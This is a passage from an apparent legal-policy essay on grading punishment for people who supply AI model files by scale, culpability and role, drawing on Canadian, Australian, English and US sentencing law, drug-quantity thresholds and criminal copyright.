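Von Hirsch judges seriousness by how much harm the conduct does or risks, and by the offender's culpability, meaning how much they are to blame for it. He compares different harms, such as theft and invasion of privacy, by how much each typically reduces a victim's quality of life. For culpability, he borrows from criminal law, which treats acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly as worse than acting negligently. He would also punish first offenders somewhat less, which would probably help many hobbyists.

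Theorists have no agreed formula for combining harm and culpability. Berman (2020) argues that the consensus behind proportionality is superficial, because theorists disagree about which features of an offence or offender make the offence serious. Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, lists further open questions, including whether punishment should rise linearly with seriousness.

Punishing suppliers of AI models in direct proportion to the number of recipients would be unworkable. If a friend who supplied one person deserved one day in prison, a hobbyist who supplied 500,000 people would deserve 500,000 days, or about 1,370 years. On any realistic scale, recipients beyond a certain number must add very little to the sentence.

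### How courts decide which cases are alike

Section 718.1 of Canada's Criminal Code requires a sentence to be proportionate to the gravity of the offence and the offender's degree of responsibility. Section 718.2(b) adds the principle of parity, under which similar offenders who commit similar offences in similar circumstances should receive similar sentences. The leading judgment in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parranto* (2021) treats parity as secondary to proportionality but not in conflict with it, because giving the same sentence in unlike cases would serve neither principle.

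One of the two men in the case, Patrick Felix, ran a drug business in Alberta. His runners filled the orders, which insulated him from the police. In five deals they sold 1,398 fentanyl tablets and some cocaine for 76,000 dollars. The trial judge gave him seven years, relying on Alberta cases with sentences of five to seven years. The Supreme Court upheld an increase to ten. The leading judgment found that those cases were poor comparisons, because the dealers had sold much smaller quantities with less sophistication, and that the national range for wholesalers was about 8 to 15 years. Two of the nine judges dissented and would have restored the seven years, because they thought the trial judge was entitled to give weight to Felix's good prospects of rehabilitation.

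Quantity helped to place Felix in a range, but it did not fix sentences within it. The leading judgment lists eight-year sentences for fentanyl trafficking in one case with 1,834 pills and in another with 11,727, more than six times as many. (Both offenders' total sentences were longer.)

A court sentencing the first supplier convicted under a new AI offence would have no comparable cases. Felix argued that appeal courts need a body of past sentences before they can set guidance. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, because that rule would make courts wait until a new drug had harmed enough people. The same reasoning would allow early guidance on AI offences, although judges would have much less evidence of harm than they had for fentanyl.

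Australian courts apply parity most strictly to people who take part in the same crime. Under *Lowe v The Queen* (1984), a co-offender can appeal if the gap between the sentences creates a "justifiable sense of grievance". In that case, one man got six years in prison and the other got probation and 200 hours of community service, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Should those who commit the same crimes get similar punishments?* Courts assess the grievance objectively, not by the offender's own feelings. *Postiglione v The Queen* (1997) confirms that sentences can still differ with culpability or circumstances.

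The High Court of Australia's *Green v The Queen* (2011) shows how strong the parity rule can be. Quinn ran a group that had grown 1,354 cannabis plants, Green had a senior role in it, and Taylor ranked slightly below Green. Taylor got three years, and a judge then gave Quinn six and Green four, partly by comparison with Taylor. Prosecutors appealed against Quinn's and Green's sentences but not Taylor's, and the appeal court raised Quinn's to eight years and Green's to five. The High Court restored the original sentences, even though every judge on the appeal court had thought them too low. It did so because the increases created an unjustified gap with Taylor's sentence and because the appeals had taken so long.

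Taylor was convicted of a different and less serious offence, but the High Court of Australia held that parity could still apply. This matters if a legislature creates tiers by making large-scale supply of AI models a separate offence, because prosecutors would then decide which charge to bring. Courts cannot use parity to review that decision, but they could still compare the sentences of people who acted together.

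The Australian rule on co-offenders probably would not cover the laboratory, the hobbyist and the friend, because they have no common plan. Australian courts aim to apply the same legal principles to unrelated offenders but do not expect their sentences to match numerically. Canada's parity rule does not require any link between the offenders.

### Limits on excessive fines

Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the severity of a penalty must not be disproportionate to the criminal offence. The rule binds EU institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law.

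The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In the leading Supreme Court case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *From Austin to Pung*, the government accepted that the money was legal but wanted to keep all of it. The Court ruled five to four that this would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. According to Fox Rothschild's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits States’ Civil Forfeiture Powers*, the Court later held that the Eighth Amendment's limit also binds the states, in a case about a car worth more than four times the maximum fine for its owner's drug offence.

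The test still gives courts wide discretion. In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), the Alaska Supreme Court allowed the state to take a man's aeroplane because he had used it to carry beer into a village that banned alcohol imports.

These limits protect people only from too much punishment. A large company cannot use them to challenge a hobbyist's lighter punishment, and they do not require a legislature to create a lighter tier. But they could restrict fines that grow with the number of copies. If a fine were one dollar per download, a hobbyist whose model was downloaded 500,000 times would owe $500,000, even if he earned nothing. He would have a good argument under *Bajakajian* if he had merely failed to file a safety report, and a much weaker one if he had knowingly distributed a tool for making child abuse images.

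Von Hirsch judges a penalty's severity by how it typically affects the offender's quality of life. On that view, a 10,000-dollar fine is a much heavier punishment for a hobbyist who earns 30,000 dollars a year than for one who earns 300,000, so equal punishment may require unequal fines. The EU's turnover-based fines for AI developers come closer to equal punishment than California's flat cap does.

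### Why compensation works differently

Unlike punishment, which depends on what the offender did, compensation depends on what the victim lost. Suppose the hobbyist's brief carelessness causes a loss of 400,000 euros, while the friend deliberately helps someone steal 20,000. The friend deserves more blame, but if both are liable, the hobbyist owes twenty times as much in compensation. This does not violate proportionality, because compensation is not meant to measure blame.

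Reducing damages, unlike reducing a prison sentence, shifts the burden to someone else. If a court halved a hobbyist's 400,000-euro damages because he was only slightly careless, his victims would bear the other 200,000 euros. A lighter tier of civil liability therefore needs a justification other than slight fault, such as keeping useful suppliers in business.

Fault still matters in civil cases, both for proving negligence and for dividing a loss among several defendants. American courts can also add punitive damages for outrageous conduct, which are punishment even though the victim receives them. Regulatory fines are also punishments when they express disapproval, so proportionality applies to the fines in the AI Act and the American state laws in a way it does not apply to ordinary damages.

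### Does reaching more people deserve more punishment?

Supplying more people usually causes or risks more harm, and harm is one of the two elements of seriousness. Scale can also be evidence of culpability, the other element. Felix had to organise runners, collect money every week and keep dealing, so the size of his business reflected many deliberate choices. In a separate opinion in *Parranto*, Justice Moldaver called for much heavier sentences for the leaders of large fentanyl operations, but not for street-level dealers or people who sell drugs to support their own addiction.

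Scale is weaker evidence of culpability when the supplier only has to upload a file once. Suppose two hobbyists remove the safeguards from the same model on the same day and post their versions with identical descriptions. A popular account links to one version, which gets 500,000 downloads, while the other gets 50. Both hobbyists did and knew the same things. If equal fault makes cases alike, parity requires the same sentence for both, and a longer sentence for the one with more downloads would punish him for luck.

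Criminal law often takes luck into account. Most legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the victim of the attempt survived only because an ambulance happened to be nearby. Defenders of this practice can say that the murderer took the risk of killing someone and should answer for the result. They could say the same of a hobbyist whose model spread.

Von Hirsch's definition suggests a compromise, because it counts the risk of harm as well as actual harm. A judge could base the sentence on how many people each hobbyist had reason to expect to reach when he posted the file. The two hobbyists would then get similar sentences. Someone whose previous models had each been downloaded 100,000 times would get a longer one, because he knew the next one would probably reach many people too. I think this is fairer than using the final download count, and the supplier's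 public record would often be enough to prove the expected reach. It would not satisfy people who think the actual number of victims should matter in itself.

### Ranking the four suppliers

Suppose criminals commit fraud with the laboratory's model or versions of it. The laboratory carelessly skipped a safety test before publishing the weights. The hobbyist removed the safeguards and ignored comments from users who boasted about their scams. The seller, who hosts the hobbyist's version, noticed that one subscriber was writing fraudulent emails but kept him as a customer. The friend knew that his acquaintance planned to cheat a particular pensioner and gave him the hobbyist's file anyway.

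| Supplier | Culpability | Stolen by people supplied directly | Stolen, including through later suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Knew of a planned crime | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Seller | Kept serving a likely criminal | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Hobbyist | Reckless about unknown users | €5 million | €5.32 million |
| Laboratory | Careless | €1 million | €6.32 million |

The table lists the suppliers from most to least culpable, although some judges would put the seller first because he profited. If we rank them by how much their direct recipients stole, the order is hobbyist, laboratory, seller, friend. The two rankings agree on only one of the six pairs, the hobbyist above the laboratory.

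If each supplier is also held responsible for thefts that relied on copies or access from later suppliers, the laboratory moves to the top of the ranking by harm, which is then the exact reverse of the ranking by culpability. Whether suppliers should be responsible for copies that other people make is a separate dispute, but it affects the result.

We cannot use proportionality to decide whether the friend or the hobbyist deserves the longer sentence until we decide how to weigh knowledge of a single crime against much greater harm. A law that graded suppliers only by scale would punish the friend least, although he was the only one who knew the intended victim. It would be better to define the offence by what the supplier knew and let the number of people he could expect to reach affect the sentence within limits. The careless laboratory would then not get a longer sentence than the friend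 merely because its model was popular. Judges would still have to decide how much extra reach should add to the hobbyist's sentence.

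## How does drug law grade supply by scale?

English judges sentence drug suppliers by the quantity of the drug and each person's role in supplying it. American federal law starts with weight and then adjusts for role. Both systems have to rank someone who supplied a lot against someone who was more to blame, as in the comparison between the friend and the hobbyist. The American experience suggests that a fixed weight threshold changes how prosecutors describe their cases, and that people with minor roles are often held responsible for very large quantities.

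### England and Wales: quantity and role together

Judges in England and Wales sentence drug supply offences using guidelines from the Sentencing Council. The judge first places the offence in a category, based on the quantity of the drug, which measures harm, and the offender's role, which measures culpability. The category gives a starting point and a range, and the judge then adjusts the sentence for aggravating and mitigating factors.

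The guideline divides offenders into leading, significant and lesser roles. Broadly, someone in a leading role organises the business, someone in a lesser role does a limited job for others, and the significant role covers most of what lies between. According to No5 (2024), a set of barristers' chambers, the court's choice of role can lead to "massive differences in sentence".

The guideline lists typical features of each role. The judgment in Crimeline's *Dyer and others* (2017) explains that the lists are not exhaustive, because people supply drugs in such varied ways, and that a single feature can be enough to establish a role. It also records that the Council refused to make selling to an undercover officer a factor in the category or the starting point, because this is a matter of chance. So at least one kind of luck does not affect the category or starting point, even though a dealer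 who sells to an undercover officer causes less harm than one whose customers use the drugs.

Using both quantity and role has had fairly wide support. DrugScope, a charity that thought the criminal courts should not have to deal with every minor drug offence, backed the Sentencing Council's plan to consider them together at the first step. The Sentencing Council (2018) reported that its early discussions with judges, the police and the National Crime Agency, and its reading of court transcripts, suggested that the three roles worked reasonably well, particularly for the more serious offences. This is evidence that professionals find the roles easy to use, but weaker evidence that offenders are placed in the right one.

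Money has been the hardest feature to handle. Day (2021), in *Drug sentencing guideline update*, notes that any financial advantage previously moved a low-level offender from a lesser role to a significant one. A runner who received a small payment could therefore be placed in the same role as someone who made a living from dealing. The Council tried to clarify this in its 2021 revision, without changing the starting points or ranges.

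### The United States: weight first

American federal law puts the weights in the statute itself. Section 841 of title 21 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to distribute a controlled drug, or to possess it intending to distribute it, and then sets minimum prison terms by quantity:

| Drug | 5-year minimum | 10-year minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 100 g | 1 kg |
| Powder cocaine | 500 g | 5 kg |
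| Crack cocaine | 28 g | 280 g |
| Fentanyl | 40 g | 400 g |
| LSD | 1 g | 10 g |
| Marijuana | 100 kg | 1,000 kg |

The maximum sentence is 40 years in the first tier and life in the second. In both tiers, the judge cannot replace the minimum term with probation, and earlier convictions for serious drug or violent crimes raise the minimum. Below both tiers, someone who distributes heroin, cocaine or another of the most tightly controlled drugs faces up to 20 years but no minimum.

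One gram can therefore double the minimum sentence, from five years for 279 grams of crack to ten years for 280. The weight also includes whatever the dealer added to dilute the drug. Five kilograms of powder that is one-fifth cocaine triggers the ten-year minimum, while four kilograms of pure cocaine triggers only the five-year minimum, despite containing four times as much of the drug.

The table also sets equivalences between drugs, treating one gram of LSD as equal to 100 kilograms of marijuana and 28 grams of crack as equal to 500 grams of powder cocaine. Some of these equivalences reflect dose size, but others are political choices. Until 2010, five grams of crack triggered the same minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. Congress then cut the ratio to about 18 to 1, though the drug itself was the same.

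Such a scale is easy to extend to a new drug. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 took the threshold weights for close chemical variants of fentanyl, which are a quarter of those for fentanyl itself, and applied them to a family of related substances. Courts had already been sentencing most cases involving these substances that way, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026).

Two parts of section 841 do not depend on weight. If someone dies or suffers serious injury from using one of the most tightly controlled drugs, the minimum sentence is 20 years, however little the defendant supplied and whether or not anyone paid. The statute also sets higher fines for organisations. In the top tier, the figure is 10 million dollars for an individual and 50 million for anyone else, such as a company. These higher fines are the closest American drug law comes to a heavier tier for corporate suppliers.

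Not everybody above a threshold serves the minimum. A study summarised in the American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) examined a policy meant to spare some federal drug defendants these minimums. Many of the people who could have benefited were already getting shorter sentences through two statutory exceptions, the "safety valve" for less serious offenders and a reduction for defendants who help the authorities. Both require the defendant to cooperate with the government, which may be dangerous. The second is also worth least to low-level participants, who may know nothing more than a telephone number.

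Judges sentence within the limits of the statute and consult the Sentencing Commission's guidelines, which have been advisory since 2005. A table in the guidelines converts the drug's weight into an offence level of up to 38. The judge adjusts this level for the defendant's role and other facts, then combines it with the defendant's criminal record to get a range in months. Weight therefore affects both the statutory minimum and the guideline range.

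### Sharing with friends

Researchers call giving or selling drugs to friends for little or no profit "social supply". In English law this is normally the same offence as commercial dealing, and the lack of a profit motive can matter only at sentencing. U.S. federal law makes one narrow exception. Under section 841, a person who distributes "a small amount" of marijuana "for no remuneration" faces the penalties in section 844, which the U.S. Code's *Part D. Offenses and Penalties* lists as those for simple possession.

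Both conditions must be met, and the provision does not define how small the amount has to be. A supplier who accepts five dollars for a joint does not qualify. The provision covers only marijuana, so handing a friend a gram of cocaine remains distribution, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Still, it shows that a legislature can write an exception for friends into a supply offence. The exception treats the giver as another user, which seems right when two people share a joint that either of them might have bought.

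Several British criminologists want to go further. Coomber and Moyle (2014), in *Beyond drug dealing*, propose a separate, less serious offence of "minimally commercial supply". It would cover people who supply friends and addicted users who sell to pay for their own drugs, since such users are closer to social suppliers than to dealers proper. They argue that the English guideline will continue to handle social supply poorly because of how it defines culpability, even though the Council tried to accommodate such cases in 2012.

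A separate offence would also change the name of the offender's conviction, which is part of the punishment if punishment expresses blame. Under current law, a judge can give a student who shared ecstasy a short sentence, but the student still has a conviction for supplying drugs, as a commercial dealer does.

Social supply may be common. Coomber, Moyle and South interviewed 60 people in Britain, half of them students, who supplied friends, and found strong evidence that they regarded it as normal (*The normalisation of drug supply*). They recruited participants through advertisements and through one another, so the interviews cannot show how many others behave the same way. But people who think of supplying as a favour are unlikely to expect a prison sentence for it, and a heavier penalty deters them only if they know it applies to them.

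The main objection to a separate offence is that profit is hard to define and prove. Suppose a student pays 50 pounds for ten ecstasy tablets. His friends take eight and give him 50 pounds between them, and he keeps the other two. He has made no money, but he has two free tablets. Counting the tablets as profit would leave hardly any social supplier eligible for the lesser offence, but ignoring them would let a dealer take his earnings in drugs and claim it too.

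Proof is harder still, because few people keep records of these exchanges and dealers often know their customers well. If prosecutors had to prove a profit motive, some commercial dealers would escape with the lesser offence by calling their customers friends. If defendants had to prove they had no such motive, some who really were supplying friends would be unable to do so. Coomber and Moyle's wording avoids part of the difficulty by allowing for a small gain, but a court would then have to decide how much is minimal. These problems seem more manageable in sentencing, where a judge can treat profit as a matter of degree, than in defining a crime, which requires a yes or no answer.

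### What happens around a weight threshold

The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 changed the US thresholds for crack but not for other drugs, which gave researchers a rare chance to study the effect of a threshold. It raised the amount of crack that triggers the ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280. Before then, nobody in the courts had a particular reason to prefer 280 grams, and few cases involved that amount. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) compares 41,253 crack cases sentenced under the 1999 to 2010 guidelines with 9,020 sentenced under the 2011 to 2015 guidelines.

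The share of cases with a recorded weight of at least 280 but less than 290 grams rose from 0.5 per cent before the change to 3.8 per cent afterwards. That is an increase of 3.3 percentage points, or about 300 extra cases. The increase was 3.4 points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants.

The cluster first appeared in the prosecutors' own case files. Tuttle found no such cluster in records of the drugs that police seized, and no sign in surveys that people were using or selling more, so it seems unlikely that dealers or the police caused it by responding to the new law. About 30 per cent of prosecutors with at least ten drug cases accounted for the cluster, and two stricter statistical methods gave similar shares, between 22 and 30 per cent.

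Prosecutors can influence the recorded weight because the law does not limit it to the drugs that police seize. They can use an informant's testimony about earlier sales, and when several people traffic drugs together, they can attribute the group's total to each member. The guidelines direct the court to "approximate the quantity" when the seized amount does not reflect the scale of the offence. The weight in the court record is therefore often an estimate by someone who knows where the threshold is.

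A kinder explanation, that prosecutors recorded only 280 grams for people who had sold far more, does not fit the slight rise in cases above 290 grams, which should have fallen. The fall came mostly between 50 and 280 grams and equals about 80 per cent of the new cluster, though the margin of error on that figure is wide. Prosecutors may also have previously stopped counting at 50 grams because they needed no more, but the share of cases just above 50 grams fell by only half a point, far too little to account for the cluster.

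Tuttle then asked whether Black and Hispanic defendants had sold larger amounts. Before 2010, recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams were almost identical across the groups. Education, age, criminal history and the amount seized did not explain the gap either. The gap was larger in states where people searched Google more often for a racial slur, which Tuttle takes as evidence of prejudice. That inference is the weakest, because states differ in many other ways. The sample also contains only 544 white defendants after 2010, but when Tuttle randomly reassigned weights to white defendants 500 times, as if race made no difference, only six runs produced a gap as large as the real one.

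Stricter proof seems to have helped. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that facts triggering a minimum sentence must meet a higher standard of proof and, if there is a trial, be decided by a jury. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams fell from 9.1 per cent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 per cent in 2014–2016. These shares are higher than those in the sentencing data partly because many of the files record no weight.

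Crack sentences still fell overall after the 2010 reform, although the clustering at 280 grams reduced the benefit. The study cannot show which defendants at that amount had really sold less. It does show that a sharp threshold gives officials a reason to push cases over it, and that this can harm some groups more than others.

### Heavy loads and minor roles

A second problem is that, even when the weight is accurate, the person holding the most drugs may have the least say in the business. The Practitioners Advisory Group (2025), which consists of lawyers who advise the Sentencing Commission, described the Commission's latest reform as a response to criticism that the drug guideline relied too heavily on quantity as a proxy for culpability.

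Drug weight can produce a high offence level even for people who played a small part. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Retroactivity Impact Analysis of Certain 2025 Amendments* (2025), about 62,000 people were in federal prison for drug trafficking in March 2025. Judges had reduced the offence level of 3,697 of them, or 6 per cent, because they had played a small part. For 2,313 of those 3,697, the weight of the drugs alone had produced an offence level between 31 and 38, the upper end of the scale.

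This overstates the mismatch somewhat, because people with light loads and short sentences leave prison sooner. The figures also don't show how many of the heaviest loads belonged to organisers. But they do show that a heavy load is weak evidence that someone was important. The 6 per cent figure is also weak evidence that minor participants are rare, because the Commission found that judges applied the reduction inconsistently and that a 2015 attempt to encourage its use had no lasting effect.

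The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 833*, in force since 1 November 2025, responds in two ways. First, it lowers the cap on the level that drug weight can set, to 32 for a defendant who gets any reduction for a minor role and to 30 for one who gets the largest reduction, which is four levels. For example, a defendant whose drug weight sets a level of 38 and who gets the largest reduction now ends at 26 (30 minus 4). Before the amendment, he would have ended at 28 (32 minus 4). Without any finding about his role, he would stay at 38.

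These levels still mean long sentences. Filter's *Feds Take Small Steps Away From Life Sentences for Street-Level Drug Selling* puts level 32 at roughly 10 to 22 years, before the judge subtracts levels for the defendant's role.

Under the second change, couriers, lookouts and people who run errands or pass on messages should generally get the four-level reduction. A two-level reduction is generally right for other low-level work, such as distributing "user-level quantities for little or no monetary compensation" or supplying mainly for a reason other than profit, such as fear or a romantic or family relationship. This is close to Coomber and Moyle's idea, but the Commission applies it to the sentence and leaves the offence unchanged.

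The new instruction also lets a defendant qualify for the reduction even if he acted alone or was no less to blame than the average person in the scheme. Under the old approach, one of ten couriers could lose the reduction because he was typical of the group. The change matters for small suppliers because it separates doing a minor job from being minor compared with the others in the case.

Commission staff estimated that if courts applied the new ceiling to people already in prison, only 650 of the 2,313 would have a lower range, and their average sentence would fall from 81 months to 69. The ceiling would change nothing for another 200 because they were serving a statutory minimum, which the Commission cannot lower. Criminal Legal News' *US Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) criticizes the Commission for promising a further look at the drug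 penalty structure for 2026 and producing far less.

### A courier and a dealer

An invented case shows how much the two systems differ. A man with no criminal record drives 20 kilograms of cocaine across the country once, for 1,000 dollars. He knows only the person who hired him. A second man buys 100 grams of cocaine a month and sells it to 40 regular customers. He sets the prices, finds his own supplier and makes about 3,000 dollars a month. Police catch both men with the drugs.

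| | Courier: 20 kg, one trip | Dealer: 100 g a month |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in a year | 1,000 dollars | 36,000 dollars |
| US statute | At least 10 years | No minimum, up to 20 years |
| US guidelines, role | Four levels off, with a ceiling of 30 | No reduction |
| English guideline, quantity | Very large | Small |
| English guideline, role | Probably lesser | Significant or leading |

In the United States, the courier has four times the amount that triggers the ten-year minimum, and the dealer has a fifth of the amount that triggers the five-year minimum. The courier's minor role does not lower his minimum. He can get below it only if he qualifies for one of the two exceptions, and then the new ceiling in the guidelines would help him a great deal. His chances are reasonable, since 335 of the 650 people in the Commission's estimate had received the safety valve. If he will not talk to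 the government, he gets at least ten years.

The dealer's minimum sentence depends on how much of the drug prosecutors can attribute to him. If they rely only on what the police found, he faces no minimum. If they could prove five months of sales and charge the total of 500 grams, his minimum would be five years. He would still be far better off than the courier, who made one trip for a thirty-sixth of what the dealer earns in a year.

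An English judge would consider the courier's role at the first step, so the courier would not need an exception to benefit from it. He might still get a longer sentence than the dealer, because twenty kilograms would supply the dealer's customers for more than 16 years, and a guideline that ignored quantity would treat very large and very small supplies alike. But the gap between their sentences should be smaller than in the United States, because the judge would also count the dealer's independence against him at the first step.

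Neither result is obviously right. The courier helped to move far more cocaine, while the dealer made more of the decisions, over a longer period and for more money. The English approach at least requires the judge to consider both quantity and role in every case. It is less predictable, because the courier cannot be sure in advance that a court will accept that his role was lesser. Under the American threshold, anyone can look up the minimum sentence, but that certainty is less useful if prosecutors can choose the weight.

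### What the drug model takes for granted

Both systems need a quantity that a court can establish. Drugs suit this well because police can weigh them and a laboratory can identify them. But the diluted cocaine and the cluster at 280 grams show that the recorded weight can differ from the amount of drug that anyone supplied. A measure for AI models that relied on estimates would be vulnerable to the same distortion, and there would be no seized package to check it against.

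They also rely on drugs being sold. Someone who has a large amount has either paid for it or is working for someone who did, so a small fee for a large load suggests a courier. Payment also helps courts roughly distinguish dealers from people sharing with friends. Payment would be a much less informative test for a product that people give away to strangers, as the hobbyist does with his model.

The last assumption is that a bigger load usually means more doses, more users, more harm and a more important trafficker. Couriers are the familiar exception because they can carry large loads while playing a minor role, and both countries have had to write rules for them. American lawmakers also had to decide how harmful a gram of each drug is, and they later revised their decision on crack.

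The link between weight and harm nevertheless has a firm physical basis. A gram of cocaine can be used only once, so 20 kilograms can supply only a limited number of people, however many times it is resold. A dealer who sells his last gram has to buy more before he can supply anyone else.

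## Where does the comparison with drugs fail for files that copy at no cost?

Unlike a gram of cocaine, a model file remains after someone uses or shares it. A hobbyist whose model is downloaded 500,000 times still has it, and so does everyone who kept the file. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how much harm he did or how much blame he deserves, although his role, purpose, knowledge and profit still matter. Legislatures and courts have faced the same problem with copied music, abuse images and files for printing guns, and most of their rules do not depend on the number of recipients.

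### A file has no stock

Someone who gets a model can run it every day for years, or never. One copy used by a determined fraudster may therefore do more harm than 100,000 copies that people try once.

Hardly anybody needs a kilogram of heroin for personal use, so possessing that much is good evidence of intent to sell. Possessing a model file is not evidence of intent to distribute it. A hobbyist and a user who will never share the file each have one copy, and either could use it to supply half a million people.

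Seizures also achieve less against files than against drugs. Seizing a kilogram of cocaine reduces supply by a kilogram until somebody replaces it, but seizing the hobbyist's computer leaves 500,000 copies elsewhere, and the host may still be sending out new ones. A seizure could stop the file's spread only if police reached the supplier before he published it.

### How many copies one upload produces

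Recipients decide how far a file spreads, and a simple formula shows how much depends on them. Suppose a supplier gives a file to one person, and each recipient passes it on to r others on average. The first recipient has one copy, the people he supplies have r copies between them, the people they supply have r × r, and so on. If r is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the total is:

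1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5, when every second recipient passes the file to one other person, the total is 2 copies. At r = 0.9, it is 10. If r is 1 or more, each generation is at least as large as the last, so the total grows without limit, although in practice the spread ends once everyone who wants the file has it.

If each copy of a file leads on average to r further copies, with r below 1, then 500,000 downloads from a public page lead to 500,000/(1 − r) copies, including the original downloads.

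| People each recipient supplies, on average (r) | Copies from one direct recipient | Copies from 500,000 direct recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 million |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Nobody seems to have measured r for model files. It is probably low for a popular model on Hugging Face, because a user can share the model by sending a link to the original page instead of a copy of the file. It would be higher for a file that the main sites have removed, since people can then get it only from someone who kept a copy. Removing a file would therefore reduce direct downloads but raise r.

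When r, the average number of new copies made directly from each copy, is close to 1, a small error in r greatly changes the estimated total, which is 10 copies at r = 0.9 and 20 at r = 0.95. A court could not estimate r that precisely, so it could not reliably say how many indirect copies a supplier had caused. This sensitivity is also a reason not to ignore small suppliers altogether. If a law reduced r from 0.9 to 0.8, the total would fall from 10 copies to 5, even though most of the people it deterred would have supplied only one or two others.

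The average also hides large differences between recipients. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 recipients keep the file to themselves, and the other one posts it where 900 people download it. Then r is 0.9, and giving the file to one acquaintance leads to 10 copies on average. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, the acquaintance's copy is the only one, and in the remaining case there are about 9,000. If 1,000 people each gave the file to one acquaintance, a judge who sentenced them by the number of copies would punish about one of them for 9,000 copies and the others for one each, although they had all done the same thing.

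### First publication and re-upload

Once a file is widely available, another copy may change almost nothing. Researchers who assess AI models use the concept of marginal risk, which Zhang explains as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. The same concept applies to copies. Suppose the laboratory's weights are already on 100 websites and somebody posts them on another, where 10,000 people download them. If 9,900 of those people would otherwise have used one of the other sites, the re-upload added only 100 copies, or 1 per cent of its download count. The friend may have added nothing, because his acquaintance could have downloaded the file himself.

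The laboratory's decision to publish had a much larger effect. Until then, nobody outside the laboratory could run the model without permission, and every later copy and modification depends on that first release. If a model is dangerous, publishing it for the first time should normally count as far more serious than re-uploading it.

However, extra copies make a file harder to remove. Suppose each site that hosts the file has a 50 per cent chance of taking it down within a year, independently of the others. The chance that the file is still online after a year is then 50 per cent with one site, 75 per cent with two, and 99.9 per cent with ten. An eleventh site adds only 0.05 percentage points. Early re-uploads therefore matter, and someone who re-uploads a file after the main sites have removed it may do nearly as much harm as the original publisher.

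A newly published file may also add nothing to what is already public. Zhang reports that before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, but open-weight models already released by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The first developer to publish a model at that level had therefore already supplied much of what OpenAI's would add. OpenAI still concluded that its release could add new biological capabilities, so similar scores on one test do not show that a release adds nothing. Such comparisons also need an agreed baseline, which Zhang says is often difficult to establish.

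The hobbyist re-uses the laboratory's work, but he is the first to publish his own version. He adds a good deal if he is the first to remove the safeguards from a very capable model, but very little if twenty people have already done it. 10a Labs counts hundreds of new uncensored models a month, and with automated tools a second version of a popular model may appear within days of the first.

Re-uploaders should not escape responsibility entirely on this ground. Each of the 101 websites could claim that the other 100 made its copy redundant, and if courts accepted that argument, none would be responsible. Courts do not acquit drug dealers just because their customers could have bought elsewhere. It would be more sensible to convict a re-uploader who knowingly supplied a prohibited file, and give a shorter sentence if the file was already easy to get.

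### Responsibility for copies that other people make

If each supplier were responsible for every later copy of a file, the total number of copies attributed to suppliers would quickly exceed the number that exist. Suppose forty people pass a file along in a line, each giving a copy to the next. The first person would be responsible for 39 copies, the second for 38, and so on, for a total of 780, although only 39 copies were made.

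This may be fair, because several people can each be guilty of the same crime. American prosecutors already attribute a drug group's total to each member. But members of a drug group traffic together, while the forty people in this example may never have heard of one another.

Counting only direct recipients would avoid the problem but leave a loophole, because a supplier could give the file to one person he knew was about to post it on a popular site and then claim to have supplied a single copy. A better rule would also count later copies, but only if the supplier intended them or clearly had reason to expect them. The laboratory has reason to expect re-uploads and modified versions, while a friend who asked his acquaintance to keep the file private has much less reason to expect any.

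A download count depends on the date as well as on strangers' choices. If the hobbyist's model has 50,000 downloads in March and 500,000 in December, delaying his trial from March to December would make his offence look ten times as large. Someone who disliked him could also inflate the count deliberately. Because Hugging Face counts repeated downloads, a program that requested his file once a second could add up to 86,400 downloads a day.

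### What survives of the comparison

Purpose and knowledge carry over from drug law almost unchanged, because they concern the supplier rather than the product. Someone who knows that an acquaintance plans to cheat a pensioner is to blame for helping, whether the help is a model or a forged document.

Role still matters, but courts would need different signs of it. In the drug trade, the signs are who gives the orders, who carries the drugs and who keeps the money. With models, a court could consider who decided what the file can do, who first made it public and who can still withdraw access. The laboratory and the hobbyist both shaped what the file can do, while the friend only copied it. The seller can still withdraw access. The courier, whose role caused trouble for American sentencing, has no real equivalent because people can send files without hiring anyone to carry them.

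A lack of profit proves little when copying is free, but profit is still useful evidence. The seller's 200 subscriptions, for example, show that he chose to keep supplying the model month after month.

### Criminal copyright puts a price on copies

Until 1997, American law made copyright infringement a crime only if the offender acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. IP Mall's *Materials on the No Electronic Theft (NET) Act* shows this older wording struck out. Someone who posted copied software for free download could therefore fall outside the offence, however many people downloaded it.

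The No Electronic Theft Act closed that gap by adding a threshold. Under the statute on FindLaw, it is now a crime to wilfully copy or distribute works worth more than 1,000 dollars in total at retail within any 180 days, even for free. The offence becomes a felony, a more serious class of crime, at ten or more copies worth more than 2,500 dollars in total.

This works much like a weight threshold, with price in place of grams. If a song sells for 99 cents, the 1,011th copy takes the offender over 1,000 dollars. A person can also commit the crime by giving one friend a single copy of a 1,200-dollar program. The Act defines "financial gain" to include receiving other copyrighted works, so two people who swap albums can come under the commercial offence, which has no minimum value. Most people would treat the student who kept two ecstasy tablets for himself much less strictly.

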